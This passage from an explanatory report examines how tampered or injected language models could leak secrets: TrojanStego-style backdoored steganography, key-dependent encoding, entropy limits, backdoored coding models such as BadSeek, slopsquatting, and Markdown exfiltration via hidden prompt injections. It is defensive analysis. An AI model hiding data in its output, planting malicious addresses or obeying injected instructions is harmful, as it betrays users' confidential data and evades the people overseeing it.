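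The grouping rule explains the odd spellings and capital letters that helped the annotators. When only one word fits and its token is in the wrong group, the model has to use a different token. A vocabulary often lists "letter" and "Letter" as separate tokens with different numbers, so a misplaced capital can change the group without changing the word. The difference in length may also have helped them, especially in the pairs, although Meier and colleagues do not discuss it as a clue.

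The figures are probably too high for a single reader, because a majority of three is usually more accurate than any one of its members. If the annotators judged independently, each needed to be right only about 71% of the time for the majority to be right 80% of the time. Readers at the bank have no such list of signs and would be checking whether the letter answers the customer's question. An employee who saw "Thank you for your Letter" would most likely correct the capital without noticing the hidden message.

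However, the annotators judged each answer separately, while the bank's staff see letters from the same model every day. If a panel with 80% accuracy judged eleven answers from one model, and its errors were independent, its majority verdict would be right about 99% of the time. Staff who knew that such attacks exist could therefore become suspicious of a model as crude as these within days. Meier and colleagues did not test readers who had no warning, so it is unknown how many would become suspicious.

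Some indirect evidence comes from a much larger group of readers. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a hidden mark for recognising text from Google's Gemini chatbot. At each step, the software draws several candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities and puts them through a knockout tournament, in which a secret key influences which token wins. Someone with the key can later check whether a text contains more of the favoured tokens than chance would produce.

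Google tested the mark on nearly 20 million live answers, some marked and some not. Users rated the answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), and Dathathri and colleagues report that the mark did not reduce the quality of the text. A signal hidden in the choice of words can thus appear in millions of answers without making users rate them lower.

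However, hiding a watermark with SynthID-Text is easier than hiding a message with TrojanStego. If "Kingdom" has nearly all the probability, nearly all the candidates in the tournament are "Kingdom", so it wins whatever the key is. This weakens the watermark there but keeps the sentence normal. TrojanStego must encode a particular bit in each of the first 32 tokens, so it cannot skip a predictable word. The watermark also conveys only that Gemini wrote the text, which software can establish from many weak signals, whereas an account number must be recovered in full. Users may also give a response a thumbs-up despite noticing something odd in it.

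### A rule that depends on a key

Like the word-count scheme, TrojanStego's odd-even rule has no key beyond the method itself. Westphal and colleagues measured how serious this is in a study that appeared in January 2026 and later at the machine learning conference ICML. They used classifiers, programs that learn from examples to predict the right answer, to test how well the hidden bits could be worked out from the tokens, and the secret from the bits, without the key. Against TrojanStego, the classifiers scored 100% on both tasks.

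Westphal and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude, in a summary for general readers, that such simple patterns make the earlier attack unrealistic in practice. Their classifiers learned from outputs whose hidden bits were already known. A bank has no such outputs, and it has to suspect the model before it inspects anything. But once it suspects an odd-even rule, it can find out exactly what leaked, and so can any outsider who reads the letters.

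Their alternative groups tokens using a secret random number, the key, and the way the model represents words internally. An inspector without the key can no longer easily tell which tokens stand for 0 and which for 1, and the classifiers became substantially less accurate. The new rule was also easier for the model to learn, despite being more obscure. A token's number in the vocabulary is arbitrary, so a model has to memorise which tokens have odd numbers, whereas the new grouping follows differences between words that the model has already learned.

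The main results compare exact recovery under the two rules, for models fine-tuned with LoRA:

| Model | Type of request | Odd-even rule | Key-dependent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Everyday requests | 17% | 30% |
| Ministral, 8 billion parameters | Everyday requests | 24% | 43% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | Summaries of Wikipedia passages | 9% | 19% |

Westphal and colleagues present these as relative gains of 78%, 80% and 123%. Despite these gains, the receiver still failed more than half the time with the smaller models and four times out of five with the largest. The figures are also the best of three variants of the method. The 70-billion-parameter model learned from only a fifteenth as many examples as the smaller ones did for the same task, so its lower success rate doesn't show that larger models are worse at hiding messages.

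The 17% and 24% recovery rates are well below the 87% that made TrojanStego known, which came from a fully fine-tuned model and requests seen in training. For LoRA models and new requests, Meier and colleagues had themselves found rates of 26.7% for Llama and 15.2% for Ministral. The two teams trained their models differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but both sets of results show that recovery is much lower under less favourable conditions.

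Full fine-tuning also gave higher recovery rates in the second study. Ministral's recovery rate on everyday requests reached 78% with a key-dependent rule and 63% with the odd-even rule. On Wikipedia summaries it started at 75%, and none of the three variants improved on that. For the LoRA version of Ministral, one variant lowered recovery on summaries from 36% to 29%.

An attacker also has to guess what the victim will use the model for. The fully fine-tuned Ministral that hid secrets in 75% of its Wikipedia summaries under the odd-even rule did so in 2% of its responses to everyday requests. One variant of the key-dependent rule raised this to between 23% and 29%. Models trained on everyday requests succeeded on between 0% and 5% of Wikipedia summaries, whichever rule they used. A model trained to leak from summaries might thus leak almost nothing when the bank uses it to write letters.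 Westphal and colleagues conclude that an attack that works across tasks seems to need large and diverse training data.

The easier rule did less damage to the model's other abilities. Averaged over four benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, the LoRA version of Llama lost 18.1 percentage points under the odd-even rule and 9.1 under the best key-dependent variant. The fully fine-tuned Ministral lost more than 31 points under every rule, and its text became noticeably less coherent. The researchers doubt that anyone would deploy models with losses this large. Adding ordinary instruction-following examples to the training reduced Llama's loss under that key-dependent variant to 2.7 points, and 38% of its answers still conveyed the hidden message. The fully fine-tuned Ministral still lost 20 points or more.

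A bank therefore can't rely on poor performance to expose a tampered model, although Westphal and colleagues found traces of the secret inside the models. The researchers assessed the new models' text with automatic measures, such as how closely each sentence relates to the next. They did not repeat the experiment with human readers, so it is unclear whether people would find the text less odd than TrojanStego's.

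## How much information a text can hide

TrojanStego tries to put one bit into each token. Whether that is a lot depends on how much free choice the text leaves. Entropy, the quantity behind the branching factor of Yang and colleagues, measures that choice, and with base-2 logarithms it comes out in bits:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is again the probability of token i.

In the earlier example, where the model has written "Thank you for your", we can assume for simplicity that the word "email" has all of the remaining 10% of the probability.

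| Word | p | −log₂ p | p × (−log₂ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 0.4 | 1.322 | 0.529 |
| message | 0.3 | 1.737 | 0.521 |
| enquiry | 0.2 | 2.322 | 0.464 |
| email | 0.1 | 3.322 | 0.332 |
| Entropy | | | 1.846 |

A choice among four equally likely words has an entropy of 2 bits. If "Kingdom" has a 99% chance of following "the United" and one alternative has a 1% chance, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. A branching factor of 12 corresponds to about 3.6 bits per token, and a factor of 1.2 to about 0.26.

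### Why entropy sets the limit

The receiver sees only the words of the letter, so on average they can't learn more bits than the entropy of the sender's word choices. For the letters to look statistically normal, the sender must use each word as often as an untampered model would, so the entropy must match that model's. The sender in the example can therefore hide at most 1.85 bits in that word on average.

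If the sender hides two bits there anyway, all four words must be equally common, so "email" turns up in 250 letters out of a thousand instead of 100, and anyone who knows the normal frequencies can spot the difference by counting. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) derives the same limit for whole texts, using the entropy of the visible text because the receiver can't see how the sender's software divided the text into tokens.

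Two recent studies measured the entropy of language models' outputs and how much of it a cooperating sender can use to hide data. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) used GPT-2, a base model from 2019, to continue snippets of web text. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) used newer models of about 7 billion parameters to respond to instructions.

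| Model | Entropy in normal use (bits per token) | Hidden bits per token | Tokens needed for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.86 | 5.93 | 22 |
| Qwen2 | 1.56 | 1.60 | 80 |
| Mistral | 0.82 | 0.79 | 161 |

Two of the hidden rates slightly exceed the normal entropy because the researchers measured rates and entropy on different texts. Older methods leave much of the entropy unused. On Mistral, a 2023 scheme called Discop carried only 0.41 bits per token.

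The models also had different tasks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, but it fits Yang and colleagues' finding that assistants have less choice than raw models. All the figures are for a temperature of 1. Temperature is a setting in the inference software that flattens the probabilities when raised and sharpens them when lowered, so a lower value would reduce the entropy further.

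Mistral's output has 0.82 bits of entropy per token, but TrojanStego's rule hides one bit in every token. A model with so little entropy cannot follow that rule and keep its normal word frequencies, however well an attacker trains it.

### Two definitions of security

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats detection as a statistical test. An inspector has a text and must decide whether it came from an innocent source or from one that hides messages. Cachin measures the difference between the sources by their relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

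D = Σₓ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability that the innocent source produces text x, and Q(x) is the probability that the other source does. D is zero only if each text has the same probability under both sources. A scheme that achieves this is perfectly secure, meaning that no inspection of the text, by a person or a computer, can tell the two sources apart better than guessing.

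Forcing two bits into the four-word choice causes a divergence of 0.15 bits, which is exactly two bits minus the entropy. An odd-even rule causes a larger divergence at "Kingdom". If the hidden bits are random and the only alternative is in the other group, "Kingdom" appears half the time instead of 99% of the time, and the divergence is 0.92 bits. Divergence adds up from one token to the next, so a longer text gives the inspector more evidence.

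Perfect security is a strict demand. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, ask only that no inspector with realistic computing power can find a difference. They turn Simmons's prison into a game. The warden may draw as many innocent texts as he likes. He then gets access to a second source, which is either another innocent one or the sender's encoder, and may even choose the messages for it to hide. Finally he guesses which it was. His advantage is

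| Pr(he answers "encoder" when it is the encoder) − Pr(he answers "encoder" when it is innocent) |

A warden who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. The scheme is secure if lengthening the key makes every efficient warden's advantage shrink faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the key's length.

Hopper and colleagues proved that such schemes exist if one-way functions do. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes that they exist. The proof also requires each block of text to be uncertain enough that no possible block has a probability of half or more. "Kingdom" fails this condition as a block by itself, but a longer block that contains it may pass.

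The sender must also be able to draw several independent continuations of the same text. Hopper and colleagues call this requirement the weakest point of their constructions, because a person asked for the next sentence five times can't forget the first four answers. A language model can produce them independently, which makes the theory much more practical than it was in 2002.

### A perfect scheme and its assumptions

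*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) showed how to reach a divergence of zero with any known distribution of text. The sender first encrypts the message so that its bits look random. The software then links bits to words without changing the words' overall frequencies.

In the four-word example, a 0 could produce "letter" 80% of the time and "email" 20%, and a 1 could produce "message" 60% of the time and "enquiry" 40%. Since 0 and 1 are equally common, the four words appear in 40%, 10%, 30% and 20% of letters, just as before. The receiver still reads the bit without error.

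A coupling links two probability distributions. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a scheme for hiding messages is perfectly secure if and only if it is based on a coupling, and that the coupling with the lowest joint entropy carries the most information. When they hid 80-bit messages in text from GPT-2, the measured divergence was no larger than the computer's rounding error.

The theorem depends on assumptions that a fine-tuned model such as TrojanStego does not meet:

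| Assumption | What happens with a fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| The sender knows the exact probabilities of innocent text and preserves them | Fixed token groups ignore the probabilities, and the training changes them |
| The hidden bits look random | TrojanStego encodes plain letters, and every lowercase letter begins with 011 in ASCII |
| Sender and receiver share a key that the inspector doesn't have | The odd-even rule has no key, and a model that follows a key-dependent rule has learned it in weights that the bank holds |
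| The sender has a private source of randomness | The bank's own software makes the random draws |
| The inspector only reads, and the text arrives unchanged | Staff edit the drafts |

Pang and Bai state that both the sender and the receiver must be able to compute the model's full probabilities at every step. An outsider without the customer file can't do this, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to an attacker who can only alter the weights.

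Even if a sender meets every assumption, the text only matches the model's ordinary output. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that generative models still struggle to imitate complex distributions and that normal content changes over time. An inspector who expected letters written by people might notice that a machine had written them, though not that they contained a hidden message.

Another recent result can look like a contradiction. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, considers a text that someone rewrites to carry a payload while keeping its meaning. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Shportko proves that

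K(new text) ≥ K(original) + K(payload) − O(log n)

where n is the combined length of the messages. The rewritten text must therefore be more complex than its original. A perfectly secure scheme has no original to compare with, because it generates the text from scratch, and ordinary sampling also fills a text with random choices. For short secrets the last term matters too. The formula leaves its exact size open, so it could swallow most of a 32-bit payload.

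### One text inside another of the same length

*LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) shows that a cooperating sender with the right software can hide a text inside another with the same number of tokens. The paper's method, Calgacus, hid a paragraph attacking Julius Caesar in a recipe for roast boar and in a speech praising Caesar. An 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop can hide or recover a paragraph in seconds.

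Calgacus works because ordinary prose is predictable. The disguise copies the secret text's pattern of likely and unlikely tokens, so an obvious word in the secret becomes an obvious word in the recipe. When Norelli and Bronstein hid a random string of 32 letters and digits, which has no such pattern, the recipe turned into nonsense about "deep cooks souls pocket magazine pages". Passwords and encryption keys resemble that string more than prose, so the method is least suited to the short secrets a thief might want most.

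To test whether Calgacus produces plausible text, Norelli and Bronstein took 1,000 Reddit posts, cut to 85 tokens each, and hid three of them in 100 disguises each. The probabilities Llama 3 assigned to the disguises fell within the range for real posts, but were on average lower than those of the posts they concealed. Norelli and Bronstein attribute the gap to positions where one word is almost certain. After "Gaius Julius", for example, Llama 3 gives "Caesar" a probability above 95%, but the disguise uses it only if the secret text also has its most likely token at that position. In a magazine article they examined, only about 40% of tokens were the most likely choice. Calgacus is therefore not perfectly secure, and Norelli and Bronstein don't claim that it is.

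The receiver needs the same model, a secret prompt and exactly the same probabilities, which different graphics chips may not produce. The method suits an employee who wants to smuggle out a memo and has agreed on this setup with an accomplice. Altering the model's weights is not enough to run the method, because it also needs software that chooses every token.

Even when the sender and receiver cooperate, the receiver can misread the hidden message, because the same visible text can correspond to more than one sequence of tokens and the receiver's software may pick a different one from the sender's. In Yan and Murawaki's *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025), the receiver failed to extract a 128-bit message correctly about 5% of the time with one model, 7% with another and 10% with a third.

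### From a password to a memo

At one bit per token, a secret needs as many tokens as it has bits. The last two columns show the minimum number of tokens if the sender uses all the entropy available from Mistral or GPT-2, but no more.

| Secret | Tokens at 1 bit each | With Mistral's entropy | With GPT-2's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no fact | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Four characters | 32 | 39 | 6 |
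| An eight-digit account number, stored as text | 64 | 78 | 11 |
| A 256-bit encryption key | 256 | 312 | 44 |
| A 5,000-word memo | 30,000 | 36,500 | 5,100 |

The figures for the memo assume 30,000 characters and ideal compression to about one bit per character. Without compression, at eight bits per character, hiding the memo would take 240,000 tokens at one bit per token.

A 300-word letter has about 400 tokens, enough in principle to hide an encryption key. Hiding the memo would take 75 such letters. Calgacus could hide it in a single 5,000-word text, but only by encoding about 4.5 bits per token, more than five times Mistral's entropy. That text would be statistically distinguishable from Mistral's normal output.

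The size of a secret also depends on what the receiver already knows. The name of one customer out of a million takes only 20 bits if the receiver has the list, and an eight-digit number takes 27 if both sides treat it as a number. Whether a merger will go ahead takes a single bit, though it may be the company's most valuable secret.

### What happened with longer secrets

Meier and colleagues trained their models only on 32-bit secrets, then tested them on secrets of 8 to 64 bits. For secrets of up to 32 bits, the LoRA version of Llama encoded 99.4% to 99.9% of bits correctly. For secrets of 40 to 64 bits, accuracy fell to between 80.4% and 88.5%. The account number in the bank's letter, stored as text, would take about 64 bits and would arrive with seven to thirteen wrong bits on average.

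Meier and colleagues compare the share of bits recovered correctly with the 50% expected from random decoding, which makes the results look better than they are. Their standard secrets were four lowercase letters. In the eight-bit code for a lowercase letter, three bits are always the same, and some of the others are more often 0 than 1. Someone who knew only this could guess about 71% of the bits correctly without reading any output. The models also reached about 71% when the secret was in the middle of a Wikipedia passage, so their outputs may have revealed only that those secrets were lowercase letters.

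An average can hide a similar problem in the longer secrets. If these were also lowercase letters, a model that sent the first four of eight letters correctly and the last four incorrectly would score about 85%. The receiver would have half the password but couldn't tell where the correct part ended.

The models might well do better with suitable training, as Meier and colleagues expect. In another of their tests, which supports this, the receiver started reading further into the answer, where the models repeat the secret. Between the 65th and 96th bits, the fully fine-tuned Llama still encoded 96.1% correctly, but Ministral only 81.4%. Llama could evidently follow the rule over a longer text, so the poor results for longer secrets are probably due in large part to the 32-bit training. No test used a secret close to the length of an encryption key. Meier and colleagues add that very long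 outputs may arouse suspicion and that many programs limit answer length by default.

### What many letters would change

Passwords, short keys, names and yes-or-no facts are the secrets most at risk, because they fit into one ordinary-looking letter. Repeating a secret across several letters makes it easier to steal, because the receiver can correct errors by majority vote. This only works for errors that vary from one letter to the next, so it can't recover the second half of a password if the model never sends it.

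Sending more letters helps less when the secret is a whole document. The memo would have to be in the model's prompt for all 75 letters, which is unlikely if each goes to a different customer. A model with fixed weights also has no record of which part it sent last, unless the application stores old conversations. The receiver would have to find all the parts and put them in order, and staff could ruin any of them with a small edit.

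Codes that survive editing carry far less information. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that robust watermarks carry about one bit per block of text containing roughly 128 bits of entropy. At Mistral's rate of entropy per token, a block is about 156 tokens, so a four-character (32-bit) password would need about 5,000 tokens.

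The total can still be large for an organisation that writes a lot. Rinberg and colleagues consider hosted services that send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, enough for a thief to extract a model's weights. They propose replaying the model's computation to limit the leak. At one bit per token, a bank that sends 1,000 letters a day could leak at most about 50 kilobytes daily. Since each letter draws on a different customer's file, the more likely loss is a thousand separate account numbers.

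## Generated code, links and images that contact the outside

In the leaks described so far, an outsider has to obtain the model's text and decode it. An output can also leak data by making a machine send a request to the outsider's server, in which case the data doesn't have to be hidden in the wording. For example, the bank might ask its model for a small program that sorts customer files, and one line of the program might upload the files to the outsider's server. Anyone who read that line would see what it does, so the attack depends on nobody reading it before the program runs.

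A request can carry data because a web address can contain more than the name of a website. The address of a search results page, for instance, usually includes the search words. A machine that opens an address sends all of it to the server, and servers commonly log the addresses they receive. The outsider can read the data from that log without a key. At eight bits per character, 500 extra characters in an address hold 4,000 bits, which is 125 times as much as a TrojanStego secret.

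Other requests fetch a program that collects data from the machine it runs on. That data can include secrets that were never in the model's prompt, so keeping confidential files away from the model doesn't protect them.

There are three main cases:

| What the model writes | What sends the request | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Code that names a package or a web address | The machine that installs or runs the code | Run the code, or let an agent run it |
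| A link | The reader's browser | Click the link |
| An image or other HTML element | The chat window | Nothing, once the answer is on the screen |

An air gap stops such requests on the isolated machine, but people often move generated code to a connected one.

### Code that contacts a fixed address

Shrivu Shankar made BadSeek in February 2025 from Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model with 7 billion parameters. He changed only part of the model's first layer, so that it acts as if instructed to include a web domain he owns. When a user asks for a web page, BadSeek adds an element that loads a script from that domain. In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, Shankar calls the model otherwise nearly identical to the original, but he doesn't report how often the backdoor works.

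If the bank published a page written by BadSeek, every visitor's browser would fetch and run the script, which could read what customers typed into the page. Shankar showed that the model inserts the script element, but he did not report using it to steal data.

ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (October 2026) describes an altered version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the company connected to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model worked normally until a trigger phrase appeared in the user's message. It then had the agent download and run a script from an address the company controlled. The script looked for files containing passwords and access keys and sent what it found to a server.

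In tests, the model gave the malicious command in response to all 50 messages with the trigger and the correct one in response to all 50 without it. With only 50 tests of each kind, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. ProjectDiscovery chose the trigger and supplied it, but a real attacker would need a phrase that turns up in the victim's work. The company suggests a customer's name. The whole project cost less than $50, so money is not much of an obstacle.

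Neither BadSeek's web page nor ProjectDiscovery's command encoded a secret, so the two demonstrations are not evidence that a model can hide a chosen secret in code. If the customer in the bank's letter had a different account number, a model like TrojanStego would choose different words, but the web page and the command would stay the same, so nobody could learn anything about the account by reading them.

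A fixed address is also much easier to teach a model than a code for arbitrary secrets, which may explain why ProjectDiscovery's model never failed in its tests while TrojanStego delivered the whole secret at most about 90% of the time. If the victim's machine is connected, the fixed address is more useful to a thief because the script can take whole files, and the owner of the address can replace the script months later without changing the model.

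An attacker can get a model to write a fixed address without altering its weights. Pillar Security used this as one of two tasks to test the tampered chat templates described earlier, which add hidden instructions to the model's input. According to the company's *From discovery to large scale validation*, the models wrote the attacker's address more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present and showed no measured change in behaviour without it. Results varied by less than 5% between the four inference programs.

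A program also names its dependencies, the ready-made packages of code that it loads, and programmers can often choose among several that do the same job. Nobody appears to have published a way to hide data in the choice among legitimate dependencies, so it is unknown how much data this could carry or whether reviewers would notice. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), which evaluates protection against covert channels in language models, gives examples that use likely next words, synonyms and invisible characters. The closest work to a dependency channel is *Shape-Shifting Malicious Code in Software Backdoors via Language Models* (2026), which presents a way to disguise malicious code as harmless documentation and configuration files, but this brings code into an organisation and takes no data out.

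### Invented package names

Public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript) offer millions of packages. A developer can install one with a single command, and its code can then read any file the developer can read.

Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist. A developer who tries to install one normally just gets an error message. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can therefore find out which names models tend to invent and publish malware under them, which is called slopsquatting. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model or know who the victims are.

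Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming requests each in April and checked the packages they named against the live registries in November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, was 4.8%. An earlier study led by Spracklen, on models from 2023 and 2024, found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best open models have evidently caught up, but Churilov did not test the smaller ones that many organisations run themselves.

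Such measurements can easily count correct code as wrong. For example, Python programs import the image package Pillow under the name "PIL", so a check that looks for a package called "PIL" counts a correct import as an error. Churilov's first figures included errors of this kind, and correcting them and some smaller mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

Of the 2,282 package names that models invented in the study, people had registered 25 about six months later, or roughly 1%. One had contained malware and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers from using the names. If models invented the registered names about as often as the others, roughly one package mention in 2,000 would lead to a package that somebody registered afterwards. The risk could be higher, because an attacker would choose the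 names that models invent most often. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a single malicious package could reach users of several models.

Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for six months, but attackers did not rush to use them. Names on the list were no more likely to become packages than others, though the comparison was too small to detect anything but a large increase. A more immediate danger is that the models also suggested at least 23 packages that had once contained malware and that the registries had removed.

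In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave 300 programming requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the size that people run locally, and let it try again whenever their detector flagged a package. After the retry, the detector still flagged packages for none of the data engineering requests, 5% of those on security and operations, and 73% of those designed to elicit invented names. The rate at a bank whose developers ask for routine programs would be much closer to the low end.

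Raj and Sahu also report that half of the flagged names already existed on PyPI. They regard these packages as squatted names and poor imitations of well-known projects, which is doubtful for many of them. Of the 90 flags for existing names, 36 were for "pil", the name correct code uses to import Pillow, and another 18 were for names used to import other genuine packages. The detector read both import lines and install commands, so many of these flags may have been for correct code. Raj and Sahu are still right that checking whether a package exists is not enough, since a package published by an attacker would pass that check.

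Models also invent other identifiers, such as addresses for code repositories, the online folders where programmers share their projects. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* that models invented addresses in up to 85% of cases when asked for a copy of a repository.

### Malicious addresses from the training data

In November 2024, a man asked ChatGPT for a script to buy cryptocurrency on a particular trading site. The site had no official way for programs to trade on it, and ChatGPT wrote a script that used a fraudulent service instead. The script sent his wallet's private key to that service. He lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it.

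*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes this case and notes that the thieves had spread instructions for their service on GitHub and other developer sites. Unlike BadSeek, this was a real theft, in which generated code sent the secret out. The theft did not require an altered model or a hostile document in the conversation. ChatGPT is a hosted service, but a local model trained on the same pages could write the same script.

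Chen and colleagues measured how often models write malicious addresses into code. They had language models turn pages from known scam sites into ordinary-sounding programming requests, then gave more than 265,000 requests to four models, including the open-weight Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained an address that at least one of three detection services flagged as malicious. The rate in everyday work is probably much lower, because all of these requests were based on the content of scam sites.

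The researchers then collected 1,377 requests for which all four models had written malicious addresses and tried them on seven newer models. The newer models failed on between 12.9% and 47.3% of the requests, including 45.6% for the open-weight Qwen3-Coder. Chen and colleagues call this a stress test and warn against reading the results as natural rates. About a quarter of the requests also included a scam site's name, so it is less surprising that the models used one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest failure rate partly because its filter blocked 40% of the requests.

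Llama Guard 3, a general safety filter, caught 8.4% of 3,452 malicious outputs, and OpenAI's moderation service caught none. Such filters screen for harmful content, and a program that calls a fraudulent trading service looks much like one that calls an honest one. Chen and colleagues recommend extracting every address from generated code and checking it against databases of malicious sites. This would stop many known scams but not new ones. It would probably also miss ProjectDiscovery's script, which was on GitHub, a site that developers use every day.

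### Defences for generated code

An approved package list is the most direct defence against invented names. The organisation keeps copies of packages it has examined, and its machines can install only those copies. A developer who requests an invented package then gets an error, even if an attacker has registered the name. However, someone has to examine each new package, and developers have to wait.

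A lock file records the exact version of each package a program uses, often with a checksum that changes if anyone alters the contents. The bank therefore keeps getting the version it approved, even if a thief takes over the project and publishes a malicious update. A lock file doesn't protect the bank from a package that was already malicious when the bank chose it.

Neither measure catches an address written directly into a program, such as BadSeek's domain or the fraudulent trading service. Code review can catch it, especially if software first lists every outside address in the code. Shankar objects that developers may run code on their own machines before anyone reviews it, and that a backdoor could be as small as a one-letter mistake in a package name. An approved package list would block the misspelt package, but his point about timing is harder to answer. The man who lost $2,500 went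 through several rounds of debugging with ChatGPT without questioning the address, and a coding agent can run a command before anyone has time to look at it.

Running the code without network access would have stopped ProjectDiscovery's attack, because the agent could not have downloaded the script. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* recommends running agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to files and the network. It also advises organisations to require approval for commands and to keep passwords where the agent can't reach them, which leaves a malicious script less to steal.

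A sandbox protects the bank only while the code is inside it. A web page written by BadSeek would look fine in an offline test, apart from a script that failed to load. Once the bank published the page, every visitor's browser would start fetching that script. Code that will later run on a connected machine therefore needs a review as well as a sandbox.

### Links and images in the chat window

Generated code can't send anything until it runs, but a chat answer can trigger a request as soon as it appears. Many chat windows format answers using Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. To show an image, the window fetches it from the address in the answer. If the model has put confidential text into that address, the request delivers the text to whoever owns the server. The programmer Simon Willison, who collects reports of such attacks on his blog, calls this Markdown exfiltration.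 HTML, the language of web pages, has other elements that load outside content the same way.

A link can carry the same data, but someone has to click it. The reader often sees only a label, such as a document's title, not the address behind it. PromptArmor lists a 2024 case in which disguised links in answers from Slack's assistant could leak messages from private channels.

A model usually writes such an address because of a prompt injection in a web page, email or file that the user asks about. The tampered models described earlier relied on labelled secrets, but an injected instruction can describe the data the attacker wants, and a capable model can usually find an account number in a customer file.

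### The flaw in Ollama's chat window

PromptArmor's *Unpatched Ollama Vulnerabilities* demonstrates an attack of this kind on the desktop version of Ollama. A user asks the model about an online guide that contains instructions in tiny white letters on a white background. The model follows these instructions and includes HTML in its answer. Ollama's chat window displays the HTML as a working web page, which covers the whole window with the attacker's site. The user may then type a password into the site, thinking it belongs to Ollama. Closing and reopening the program doesn't remove the false page.

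PromptArmor also found three ways to take data without a click or approval from the user. In two of them, displaying the answer loads outside content, through Markdown images in one and HTML elements in the other. The third uses Ollama's web search tool, which the model can direct to an address the attacker chooses. In PromptArmor's example, that address included data from documents the user had uploaded earlier. Changing how answers display would not fix the third, because the request comes from the tool.

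The company reports no success rates, so it is unclear how often a model would follow the hidden instructions. A small model might follow them less reliably, or be worse at recognising them as an attack.

PromptArmor says it reported the flaws to Ollama on 18 December 2025, followed up four times and never got a reply. It published its account on 28 May 2026, although its later list gives the date as June. Ollama appears to have made no public statement about the flaws, and they appear to have no entry in the CVE system, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The claims therefore depend on one vendor's account, but other people can check them because they describe specific behaviour in a free program.

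A separate case makes Ollama's silence more believable. *CVE-2026-42248* (2026), a notice from Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, describes two other flaws in Ollama, one of which is that the program downloaded code without checking whether it had been altered. Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* reports that the people who found the flaws received one acknowledgement from a maintainer and then nothing more. CERT Polska took over after five weeks and published its warning on 29 April 2026. These flaws concern Ollama's updates on Windows, so the notice does not confirm anything about the chat window.

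### Twenty flaws in AI products

PromptArmor lists the Ollama case among 20 vulnerabilities it has found in AI products, and states that none resulted from where the model ran. Nine involve how an application displays the model's output. Eight of these use images, and the Slack case uses links. Ten of the 20, including one of the nine, involve weak human approval, such as an agent that could send emails or run commands without a proper check.

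The list supports PromptArmor's argument that moving a model in-house does not fix flaws in the application around it. If the bank replaced a hosted model with a local one but kept the same chat window on the same network, a hidden instruction in an email could still cause a customer file to leak. But PromptArmor selected the cases from its own findings, and most of the products are commercial online services, so the list can't show how common such flaws are in software for local models. It also includes no case of altered weights.

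### Defences for displayed output

The simplest defence is to display answers as plain text. An image then appears as text containing its address, and the chat window fetches nothing. This works whether the cause is a hidden instruction, a tampered template or a backdoor in the weights. Users lose headings and tables, which matters little for a letter but may annoy someone reading long reports. They can still copy a suspicious address into a browser, but they would see the whole address first.

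An application that keeps the formatting can remove dangerous elements from the answer before displaying it. It can also use a content security policy, a set of rules for which sites a page may contact. For another product, PromptArmor recommends such a policy and also blocking each outside image until the user has seen its full address and approved it. Approval is the weaker measure because people who see many such requests tend to accept them without reading.

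Data can still leak through the sites that a content security policy allows. Willison describes a flaw in the email program Superhuman, whose policy allowed images from a Google domain. Google Forms, a service for online questionnaires, uses the same domain and stores data that arrives in a request. A hidden instruction in one email could therefore make Superhuman's assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial and medical information, to the attacker's form. Superhuman treated the problem as urgent and fixed it. A bank whose chat window only has to show text would be safer allowing no outside sites.

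Blocking the request is more dependable than trying to stop the model from obeying hidden instructions, because it works even when the model obeys. eWeek cites a review of 78 studies, which found that attackers can get past many published defences by adjusting their instructions. Any tool that lets the model search the web or open addresses needs its own restrictions, because it can send data out even if the window displays only plain text.

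## Timing, formatting, invisible characters and random seeds

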